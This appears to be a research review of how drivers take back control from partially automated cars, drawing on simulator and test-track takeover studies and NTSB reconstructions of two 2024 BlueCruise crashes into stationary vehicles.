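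One of the experiments in Liang's review gives an idea of what this means for safety. In dense traffic, young drivers with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds between drivers. Suppose their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common choice for lopsided data like these. About 11% of them would then take longer than 5 seconds, and about 1% longer than 7. A car that gave 5 seconds' warning would seem to leave the average driver a comfortable margin, yet one driver in nine would not have touched the controls when the time ran out. (The log-normal shape is an assumption, so these percentages are only illustrative.)

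The data may also leave out the slowest drivers, because a participant who never responds has no takeover time to include in the average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the published averages too low. They add that accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis can't determine a safe time budget.

Researchers who recommend a time budget have suggested anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should instead predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer:

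time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Across the listed studies, the average takeover time is 2.65 seconds and the average buffer is 6 seconds. This suggests that drivers need more time after their first input than before it. But the 6 seconds was calculated by subtracting takeover times from the recommended time budgets, rather than measured as a requirement. In most of those studies, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or an even longer one. Comparing budgets of 4 and 7 seconds, for example, can show that 7 is better without establishing that it is enough.

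More warning is not always better, because a driver who gets the request very early may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. The right warning time also depends on speed. One study in the review found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Regulators still have to choose a minimum warning time that works for nearly everyone.

### Evidence from public roads

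Only five of Zhang's 129 studies used a real car. Other real-car data don't settle whether simulators make drivers seem faster or slower than they are. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, in which the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's figure. However, people testing a manufacturer's automated car are probably trained and expecting trouble, so their times may be a poor guide to how quickly an owner who is reading her messages would take over.

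Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, studied where drivers look. Thirty Volvo employees drove in ordinary traffic around Gothenburg, on roads with speed limits of 70 or 80 km/h. As in the study by Novakazi and colleagues, a second driver in the back simulated the automation, and the participants could use their phones or read while it was on. Four times during the drive, they heard a tone and got a message that the autopilot was ending. They then had six seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel.

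| Period | Share of gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary manual driving | 75% |
| The 30 seconds before the request | 41% |
| One second after the request | 8% |
| The six seconds after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |

The takeover request briefly made drivers look at the road less. When it sounded, 37% were looking ahead, but a second later nearly all were looking elsewhere, mostly at the instrument display, where a message and a shrinking red bar showed how much time was left. A different design might draw the eyes away less. Drivers' gaze returned to its normal pattern only after about 15 seconds, during which a car travelling at 70 or 80 km/h covers roughly 300 metres. Practice did not noticeably change this over the four requests.

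The study is good evidence that drivers can regain control of a car well before they are watching the road as they normally would. Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that drivers may not be ready to respond to events shortly after a request to take over. However, a driver who looks at the road 71% of the time may not understand what she sees, and a driver can sometimes see enough in one glance. The study also had no sudden hazards, so it can't show how many of these drivers would have crashed.

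### When the car gives no warning

Announced handovers are much easier to study than silent failures, because in an announced handover researchers know exactly when the driver should have noticed. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) solved this problem by making a simulated car steer slightly wrong at a set moment as it followed a tight bend at 8 metres per second (29 km/h). The car began to drift towards the edge of the road, and the driver had to notice and pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over.

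Mole and colleagues varied the severity of the failure between trials. They measured it by the time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the edge if the driver did nothing. They tested 28 failures, from one that would take the car off the road in 2.23 seconds to others that would take much longer. Twenty people each completed 192 trials. In half of these, they also had to listen to a stream of letters, press a button when they heard certain ones and keep count of them.

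The driver's safety margin is the time she has left when she takes over:

time to lane crossing at takeover = time to lane crossing at failure − reaction time

Here the reaction time is the takeover time, from the failure to the pull on the paddle. If drivers always reacted equally fast, they would keep every extra second that a milder failure gave them. If they always waited until the car was equally close to the edge, they would keep none of it. Their actual behaviour was in between. If *F* is the time to lane crossing at failure, in seconds, then on average:

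time to lane crossing at takeover ≈ 0.33 + 0.36*F*

reaction time ≈ 0.64*F* − 0.33

These estimates give the following takeover times for the four failures that every driver experienced repeatedly. The last column shows how much the same driver's takeover time typically varied from one trial to the next.

| Time to lane crossing at failure | Average reaction time | Time left at takeover | Standard deviation |
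|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 0.2 s |
| 4.68 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 0.4 s |
| 7.12 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 9.55 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 0.7 s |

Drivers thus took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond for each extra second they had. In the announced handovers at 110 km/h, drivers with four more seconds took only half a second longer, or about 0.13 seconds per extra second. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast makes sense because a gentle drift is slower to notice than a sharp one, while a chime is equally loud however near the danger is.

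The spread widened as the average rose. Most of it (61%) came from differences between trials by the same person, and 35% came from differences between people. Identifying the slow drivers would therefore not remove the problem, because a driver who reacts quickly to one failure may react slowly to the next.

The listening task reduced the time left at takeover by about 0.1 seconds and increased its spread by about 10%. These effects are small, but they occurred even though the drivers were watching the road with their hands on the wheel. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of listening tasks. This may be partly because most of their drivers received a takeover request, which a driver can hear and obey while thinking about something else.

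In the experiment, drivers left the road in only nine trials. Mole and colleagues then used their model to predict how often new drivers would fail, counting a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second remained. For a failure that gives the driver 2 seconds, they predict that 1.3% of takeovers would be unsafe, or 4.4% if the driver is also doing the listening task.

Mole and colleagues also considered a car that goes straight on in a bend. On a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres, at 60 mph, it would travel about 43 metres in 1.6 seconds before its centre crossed the edge of the lane. On a gentler motorway bend at 70 mph, it would take 2.7 seconds to reach that point. If drivers reacted one second later than they did in the experiment, more than 75% of these failures would end with the car leaving its lane. The researchers chose one second because Zhang's drivers were about that much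 slower the first time they took over.

The 75% figure shows how quickly the risk rises, but it isn't a crash rate. The one-second delay comes mostly from announced handovers, and the model was fitted to a car moving at 29 km/h. No driver faced a failure as severe as the rural one. The simulator also didn't move or make engine noise, either of which might have helped drivers notice the drift. But the participants had no traffic to deal with and had practised many times, so Mole and colleagues regard even their 1.3% as a best case.

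Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested a failure they had first observed in real cars. Their simulated Level 2 car drove well for almost nine kilometres, then reached a bend too tight for its speed and crossed into the path of an oncoming vehicle. No warning appeared until the car had crossed the line. The participants had no other task, but none of the 31 using the system kept the car in its lane.

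The drivers took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds that Paula and colleagues give for responding to an urgent surprise in manual driving. Some of the difference was the time they needed to put their hands back on the wheel. These times are measured from the moment the front tyre reached the line, so a driver who began to react then couldn't have stayed in the lane. To stay in it, she would have had to act while the car still seemed to be taking the bend normally.

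### Stopping from 110 km/h

A few seconds of takeover time add a lot to the distance a car needs to stop. Suppose a driver is travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle. If she brakes at 7 m/s², the braking alone takes:

30.6² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 67 metres

Before that, the car travels 83 metres at full speed during Zhang's average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so the driver needs 150 metres in all.

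Now suppose she sees the stationary vehicle but spends 1.5 seconds expecting the car to brake for it. The car travels another 46 metres in that time. The 1.5 seconds is an illustrative assumption. Some drivers on test tracks have crashed into obstacles while watching the road, so a delay of this kind is plausible, but a real driver might brake sooner or never brake. Each additional half-second adds about 15 metres. The table also includes a slower driver, who takes one standard deviation longer than the average in the dense-traffic experiment.

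| Driver | Takeover time | Waiting for the car to brake | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.72 s | None | 150 m |
| Average, but waits | 2.72 s | 1.5 s | 196 m |
| Slower | 4.69 s | None | 210 m |
| Slower, and waits | 4.69 s | 1.5 s | 256 m |

If the stationary vehicle is 150 metres away, the average driver stops just in time. The driver who waits has only 21 metres left to brake and hits the vehicle at about 91 km/h, which could easily kill her. The same delay would hardly matter in a cruising airliner.

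Adding the two times assumes they don't overlap. This is reasonable for an announced handover, since Zhang's average comes mainly from drivers who knew they had to act. In experiments without a request, the measured takeover time may already include some waiting, so adding 1.5 seconds could count some of that waiting twice.

### A fast takeover can still be the wrong one

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, gave 113 drivers in a simulator 8 seconds of warning at 110 km/h, and 50 of them collided with another vehicle. The car covers 244 metres in that time and the average driver needs 150 metres to stop, so by this calculation the warning should be enough for most drivers.

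The participants had been reading a text on a side screen until two seconds before the request. The car ahead then moved into the left lane and revealed a stationary vehicle, while two faster cars were approaching from behind in the left lane. A driver could brake to a stop, slow down and change lanes after both cars had passed, or move into the gap between them. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and 22 used the gap. Most of those who crashed hit the first of the two faster cars rather than the stationary vehicle. That car was visible in the mirror when the request came but was in the blind spot three seconds later. Drivers who avoided a collision later recalled the positions of the other vehicles somewhat better.

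The researchers chose this situation because about half of the drivers in an earlier experiment had failed it, so the result does not mean that 44% of ordinary handovers end in a crash. Schnebelen and colleagues also excluded a few people for technical problems or improper manoeuvres, such as losing control or not responding to the request, which removed some of the worst takeovers. But the experiment shows that a driver can respond within her time budget, with a takeover time that looks good, and still steer into another car.

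Drivers can also choose the right action but do too little of it. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, people doing the listening task turned the wheel about 12% less in their first correction, even when they had the same time left.

The right action may also be one the driver has never needed before. In a second test by Paula and colleagues, the car's emergency braking system mistook a turning vehicle for an obstacle and braked hard, with a lorry close behind. The driver could override the system only by pressing the accelerator. Of the 32 participants, 25 failed to do this, although half of the 32 had read beforehand how the system worked. Their failure is understandable, because the car was showing a collision warning and they had only moments to decide that it was wrong. Braking immediately would have counted as a fast takeover, but it would have made a collision with the lorry more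 likely.

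## Why do drivers who are watching the road still fail to act?

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested drivers who were already watching the road as their car approached an obstacle straight ahead on a test track. More than a quarter of those who needed to act hit it. Many slow takeovers happen because a driver who looks up from her phone needs time to work out what is happening on the road, but that doesn't explain these collisions.

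### Thirty minutes without a mistake

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 while it drove itself behind a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h on a rural test track near Gothenburg. The driver had to supervise, as in any Level 2 car, but special software made the driving almost faultless. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary dummy car or a full garbage bag.

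The drivers could first glimpse the obstacle as the road came over a crest, about 11 seconds before the car reached it, according to Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, who later analysed the videos in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). The lead car then hid the obstacle, and swerved when the driver's car was about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, away from it. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 70 km/h stops in 27 metres, so the driver had about 1.7 seconds to start braking. The driver could also steer around the obstacle, since the track had no other traffic.

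| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | Brief: supervise, and override if necessary | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | Half-hour class on the same subjects, with videos |
| Reminders | None | To watch the road | To watch the road; for half the drivers, also to hold the wheel |
| Obstacle | Car | Bag | Car or bag |
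| Did the car brake by itself? | Yes | No | No |
| Result | 6 drivers steered away | 5 drivers crashed | 16 drivers crashed |

In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers supervising the car looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked, but the braking prevented any crashes.

Victor and colleagues tried to correct this in the other two experiments. Drivers who looked away for more than 3.4 seconds got a reminder, followed by stronger warnings if they did not look back. With these reminders, drivers had their eyes on the road 93% of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first experiment. In the third experiment, drivers were also told in class that the car might not detect an obstacle in its lane and that they would then have to brake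 or steer.

Even so, 21 of these 76 drivers (28%) crashed. With a sample this small, the underlying rate could be from about 19% to 39%. The 16 drivers in the second experiment had already seen the system make a mistake when the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of the 16 did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 hit the bag fifteen minutes later. Some of them evidently did not learn from the drift that the car might also miss an obstacle.

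### What the crashers expected

Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. One said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop", and that by the time they went to brake, it was too late. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. When the researchers asked why they had trusted the car, several said it had driven well until then.

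The drivers also rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Those who crashed averaged 6.2, and those who did not averaged 3.8. But they gave these ratings after they knew the outcome, which may have influenced their answers. A driver who hit an obstacle she was supposed to watch for may find it easier to say that she trusted the car than to admit that she froze, and one who swerved in time may decide that she never trusted it. This probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap, but ratings made before the obstacle appeared would have been much better evidence.

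During the last 2 seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers looked ahead continuously, so looking away at the end does not explain the crashes. But the crashers had been less attentive earlier. In the third experiment, 38% of them glanced away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of the other drivers. Eleven of the 21 crashers said they had not noticed the obstacle at the first glimpse, or were unsure whether they had, although their eyes were on the road at the time. Some may have responded late because they had not taken in what they saw.

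Victor and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to ordinary traffic. All the participants worked for Volvo, though not on automated driving, and they may have trusted a Volvo more than other drivers would. They drove on a closed track with two researchers in the car, and the obstacles were soft. A few of the drivers who crashed in the second experiment mentioned that the test was controlled and that hitting the bag would probably not have been dangerous. Most of these conditions would make drivers less likely to intervene. But people who know they are in a study may be more alert than usual, and the empty track made it easy to steer around the obstacles.

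The experiments also had no group that drove the same route by hand. Some people would presumably have hit the bag in an ordinary car, and nobody knows how many. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Level 2 drivers would crash in such a situation, but it is good evidence that a substantial group of drivers still watch and wait despite training and reminders.

### Do hands on the wheel help?

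Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel might be expected to save time, because they wouldn't have to reach for it before steering. To test this, Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos of the 76 drivers and noted when each one first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. They compared the 30 drivers in the third experiment who had to hold the wheel with the 30 who did not. They also compared drivers who reported high trust with those who reported low trust.

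| Group | First sign of surprise (median) | First steering (median) | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to hold the wheel | 7.5 s before the obstacle | 1.3 s before | 9 of 30 |
| Did not have to | 7.6 s before | 1.6 s before | 7 of 30 |
| High trust | 7.6 s before | 1.1 s before | 21 of 46 |
| Low trust | 7.3 s before | 1.9 s before | 0 of 26 |

Holding the wheel made no significant difference to when drivers steered or whether they crashed. Among drivers required to hold it, most of those who crashed had their hands on the wheel in the seconds before they hit the obstacle. But each group had only 30 drivers, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 30% to 15% would have required about 120 drivers per group. Holding the wheel therefore doesn't prevent all of these crashes, though it might prevent some.

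It also applies to only one kind of emergency. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that a driver holding the wheel may automatically resist if the car suddenly steers the wrong way, and has no free hands for a phone. They cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers coped better with a car drifting out of its lane when the system made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road.

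High-trust and low-trust drivers looked surprised at about the same time, typically more than 7 seconds before the obstacle and well before the lead car swerved. But the high-trust drivers steered about 0.8 seconds later than the low-trust drivers, and the car covers another 16 metres in that time. Noticing the obstacle late can't explain this difference between the groups. High trust was not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Those who crashed seem to have shown surprise later than the other high-trust drivers, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One person coded all the videos, and identifying surprise is partly a matter of judgement.

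### When the training does not match the car

The Volvo drivers had accurate instructions. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested what happens when instructions overstate or understate what a system can do. Their 96 drivers used an Infiniti with steering assistance set to either high or low capability. The researchers told some drivers that it would handle most highway curves and others that it might have difficulty with them. In two of the four combinations, the description did not match the car.

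The participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads in Virginia and then went onto a closed track, where they sometimes texted or watched a video. On their seventh run, without any warning, either the car steered out of its lane or the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal another that had slowed from 40 to 20 mph.

Neither the training nor the car's real capability significantly affected how long drivers took to resolve the emergency. This agrees with the Volvo experiments, in which instructions did not prevent crashes. But the American result is less informative about drivers who faced the slow vehicle. The two training descriptions covered the steering, but this event depended on the adaptive cruise control, so they gave these drivers little reason to respond differently.

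Training affected how drivers behaved before the emergency. Drivers who had heard the more favourable description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel for most of the seconds beforehand, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.4). If the car really was capable, they also looked away from the road for about one more second in every 15. A description can therefore change how closely people supervise without measurably changing how they respond in an emergency.

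Several drivers did not brake for the slow vehicle and said that they had wanted to "see what the car would do". The Volvo drivers who crashed had waited in much the same way, but here waiting was often harmless because adaptive cruise control can slow down for a moving vehicle. Drivers can't easily tell this situation from one in which the system will do nothing, and each time the car does slow down, they have a little more reason to wait again.

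The two sets of experiments had different results on whether drivers learn from a surprise. After their surprise, the American drivers were less likely to take their hands off the wheel, and those watching a video looked away from the road less, by 8 percentage points. In the Volvo experiment with the lane drift, almost a third of the drivers still crashed afterwards. The results may differ because Russell and colleagues measured whether drivers supervised more closely after the surprise, while Victor and colleagues measured whether they intervened the next time. The American drivers had learned that no second surprise was planned, so their extra caution was not just fear of another test. Their trust ratings did not fall significantly, however, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on such ratings.

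### Why a growing obstacle may not trigger braking

In *Great expectations* (2018), Engström, Bärgman and colleagues use predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience, to explain how someone can look straight at an obstacle and not brake. The theory holds that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register next and responds to the prediction error, the difference between prediction and reality. A person can remove this error by changing the prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true.

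The signal that matters most here is looming, the growth of an object's image as the car gets closer. For an object straight ahead:

rate of growth ≈ width of object × closing speed ÷ distance²

When a driver closes on a car 1.8 metres wide at 70 km/h, the car's image grows by about 0.6 degrees a second at 60 metres, 2.2 at 30 metres and 8.9 at 15 metres. This growth, called looming, is therefore weak until little time is left.

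Someone who is following another car by hand, at a steady distance, expects no looming. If the car ahead slows down, its image grows, and she brakes until the growth stops. A driver who is used to adaptive cruise control expects something different. She expects the image to grow for a moment and then the system to brake:

prediction error = looming she sees − looming she expects

As long as what the driver observes matches what she expects, the prediction error is zero and nothing prompts her to act, even though she can see the obstacle. An error arises only when the car does not brake as she expected.

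The first Volvo experiment gives an idea of how late this can be. There, the car started braking 2 seconds before it would have hit the obstacle, at a distance of 39 metres. Suppose that a driver in one of the later experiments expected the same. Until that moment, a car that was about to brake and a car that had missed the obstacle would have behaved identically. She would then have had about 0.6 seconds to start braking, at 7 m/s², in order to stop. (The later drivers had not experienced this braking, so the figure is only illustrative.)

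Drivers can watch the road and still fail to act even without automation. Engström and colleagues describe a real near-crash in which a driver kept her speed while approaching a truck that was about to leave the road. She presumably expected it to be gone by the time she got there, but another vehicle blocked its way.

On this account, trust is the precision of a prediction, meaning how sure the driver is that it will come true. A driver who is very sure expects to gain little from checking, so she checks less. This leaves her poorly prepared if the system is less reliable than she thinks, which Engström and colleagues call false certainty. Too little certainty is safer. None of the low-trust drivers on the Volvo track crashed. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, the number of crashes fell, contrary to what many people expected, and took two years to return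 to its old level. Engström and colleagues suggest that drivers were careful because they no longer trusted their own predictions.

Some other evidence supports the theory. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which the car ahead braked. Drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed without warning took longer to brake than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. Safe-D (2021), an American research programme on transport safety, found that models based on looming described drivers' responses better than traditional reaction-time models. This suggests that looming affects how drivers respond, but not that drivers first subtract the looming they expect.

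The theory has more trouble explaining why some high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. If they expected the car to brake, they should have waited too. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were still predicting how the view ahead would change from moment to moment, while the drivers who crashed were monitoring only the general situation. That is possible, but the theory then explains both outcomes after the fact without having predicted either. Victor and colleagues accept that their results do not test the theory and that some drivers may simply have failed to take in what was in front of them.

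Neither explanation requires cognitive dissonance, since a driver who expects the car to brake sees no contradiction until the braking fails to come.

### Looking as evidence of readiness

A driver who is looking at her phone is not ready to take over, but one who is watching the road may not be ready either. In the last 2 seconds before the obstacle, nearly all the Volvo drivers were looking ahead, so where they were looking at that point could not have distinguished the 21 who crashed from the 55 who did not.

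*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a simulator experiment that compared automated with manual driving, which the Volvo researchers had not done. Drivers responded to developing hazards, such as a pedestrian approaching the road. With the automation on, they made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and with less time left before a collision. The effect on how soon they first looked at a hazard was much less consistent. One result was significant, and the researchers suspect that it arose by chance. Automation thus seems to have delayed action more reliably than it delayed looking. This supports the Volvo findings but isn't an exact replication, and no independent team seems to have published one. The analysis of hands on the wheel doesn't count, because it used the same drivers.

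A driver's behaviour earlier in the journey may be more informative than where she is looking when the obstacle appears. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) used the whole drive of 54 of the Volvo participants to develop an algorithm that predicts who will crash. It combines three warning signs: looking at the road too little, keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders to pay attention. The first two are different ways of supervising badly. Looking away was more common, and Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of the drivers who crashed did it. A driver who stares ahead could still pass a simple test of whether her eyes are on the road.

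Tivesten and colleagues report that the algorithm was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed, and a car with an eye tracker could run it during a drive. But 54 people is a small sample for developing such a tool, and at most 21 of them crashed. The algorithm also detects behaviour that accompanied a wrong expectation on one track, rather than the expectation itself. A driver might look away often and still know exactly what the car can't do.

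It would also be wrong about a larger share of the drivers it flags on the road, where far fewer drivers are about to crash. Suppose an algorithm catches 90% of the drivers who would fail to act and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 28% of all drivers would fail, as on the test track, then 78% of the drivers it flags would fail. If only 2% of all drivers would fail, that figure drops to 16%.

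## What role did the mismatch play in road crashes?

The Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle on the test track could tell researchers what they had expected the car to do. After a crash on a public road, the driver may refuse to talk or may have reasons to give a misleading account, so investigators rely heavily on what the car recorded. These recordings can show where the driver was looking, which pedals she pressed and whether a warning sounded, but like flight recordings, they don't show what she believed.

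American investigators at the NTSB reconstructed two of the best-documented cases in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The crashes happened eight days apart in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with Ford's BlueCruise system on hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways Ford has mapped. A camera on the steering column tracks their eyes. If they look away for 5 continuous seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime.

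### San Antonio: two alerts and three short glances

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving from San Antonio to Houston in the middle lane of Interstate 10. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The car was going 74.7 mph, above the 70 mph limit. It hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the lane, and the Honda's driver died.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet (almost 400 metres), or 12 seconds. A driver who takes over in the average time of 2.72 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 170 metres to stop from the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

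The stopped Honda was still not easy to recognise as a hazard. Traffic was light, so drivers had little reason to expect a stopped car, and from a distance a stationary car looks much like a moving one. At 170 metres, the Honda's image would have been growing by only about 0.12 degrees a second, a fifth of the rate that the Volvo drivers faced when the lead car swerved away. A driver had to look at the Honda for a while to see that it wasn't moving, and this driver didn't look for that long.

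| Seconds before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 29 | An alert with a chime, after the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 8 | The same alert again |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Eyes on the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Eyes on the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Eyes on the central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Eyes on the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Eyes on the central screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Eyes on the road |

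In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the road for 1 second in total. (One passage of the report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds, but the individual glances add up to 1 second.) The monitoring system nevertheless rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further alert.

Any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the driver-monitoring system's 5-second timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole trip, with his eyes off the road 96% of the time, without triggering an alert. The NTSB calculates that this driver was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That figure includes only the periods with some record, so the true total may be higher.

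The second alert came 8 seconds before the crash, which was early enough to prevent it. A driver at 75 mph needs about 170 metres to stop, and a car at that speed covers this distance in about 5 seconds. The car did not go on to a more urgent alert, so he presumably looked up, which was all the system required. But the alert gave him no particular reason to keep looking, because it only reminded him to watch the road and would have been the same if the road had been empty. The car never issued a takeover request because it had not detected any need for one.

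### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman driving a Ford Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the Elantra's driver had stopped behind it to help. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One was standing in the road and the other was getting out. The crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the Mach-E had been in hands-free mode for less than 90 seconds.

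The Ford gave one alert, 26 seconds before the crash, because the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds. Three seconds later, it recorded that her eyes were on the road. Throughout the last 5 seconds before the crash, it recorded her looking through the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence.

A picture the same camera took 2 seconds before impact gives a likely explanation. It shows her forearms resting on the wheel and her left hand holding a dark object that looks like a phone at the top of the wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held there. The system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can't detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

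She was probably using her phone, but this is not certain. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never obtained the phone, so they could not check whether she was using another app.

She had much less time than the driver in San Antonio. The road curved, and a driver could see the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away, which gave her about 5 seconds at her speed. Even with an average takeover time, she would have needed nearly all of that distance to stop. At 45 mph, she would have had almost 8 seconds and needed 84 metres to stop.

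She may have had even less time, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them, as the lead car did on the Volvo track. The Ford's main BlueCruise module stored only the last 2 seconds before the crash. When that recording began, the module was still tracking a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, as it left the lane. Nobody can therefore say when the Elantra came into view.

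The Ford's sensors detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking requires a 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help, and there is no record of whether the warning reached the driver.

Alcohol makes this crash much harder to interpret. About three and a half hours afterwards, a hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of the driver's blood serum. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to convert it to a level for whole blood, then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at a low and a high rate:

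0.126 ÷ 1.2 = 0.105

0.105 + 3.5 × 0.010 ≈ 0.14

0.105 + 3.5 × 0.025 ≈ 0.19

Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at a blood alcohol level of 0.08. A second test also found cannabis, but the level could have come from recent use or, in a frequent user, from much earlier use. A driver this drunk might well have hit the Elantra even when driving an ordinary car.

### What the two Ford drivers expected

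Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise does not slow down for stationary vehicles unless its sensors have previously detected them moving. A driver could easily have misunderstood this exception. Ford designed the system this way because sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle at long range, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it.

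The owner's manual does not mention this exception. It says that a separate system, automatic emergency braking, detects vehicles, including stationary ones, up to the car's top speed, though it warns of limits such as vehicles without tail lights at night. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. An owner who had read the manual carefully could still believe that the car would probably brake for a stopped vehicle with its lights on. Experience would support that belief, because the cruise control slows down behind vehicles it has detected moving and can respond to stationary ones at lower speeds.

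But there is no evidence that either driver believed this. The man in San Antonio told the police that BlueCruise was on and that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen but was definitely paying attention to the road, which the gaze data contradict. He declined to speak to the investigators. The driver in Philadelphia told the police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph. "Auto drive" suggests that she thought of the car as driving itself, but the phrase is loose, and she had been drinking and had just been in a crash.

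The NTSB nevertheless concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation. In San Antonio, it gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system. In Philadelphia, it listed alcohol impairment first, possibly made worse by cannabis, and then distraction, probably by the phone. It attributed the distraction in both crashes to overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to misuse of the system.

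Part of this conclusion is well supported. A driver who spends most of half a minute looking at a screen at 75 mph must be relying on something else to keep the car in its lane. But the gaze data would be the same whether he also expected the car to brake for a stopped vehicle or simply assumed that the lane would stay clear, as drivers of ordinary cars do when they look at a screen for too long. That assumption would be a mistake about the road rather than an expectation mismatch about the system.

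The investigators also say that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. That is reasonable for the San Antonio crash, since the driver had owned the car from new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. The evidence does not support the same conclusion for Philadelphia, because the investigators could not establish how much experience the driver had with the car.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) warns against hindsight bias in judging operators' errors and argues that these errors arise from the environment in which operators work. For example, in 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road at Williston, Florida. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Dobbe quotes the official finding that the design permitted the driver's prolonged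 disengagement.

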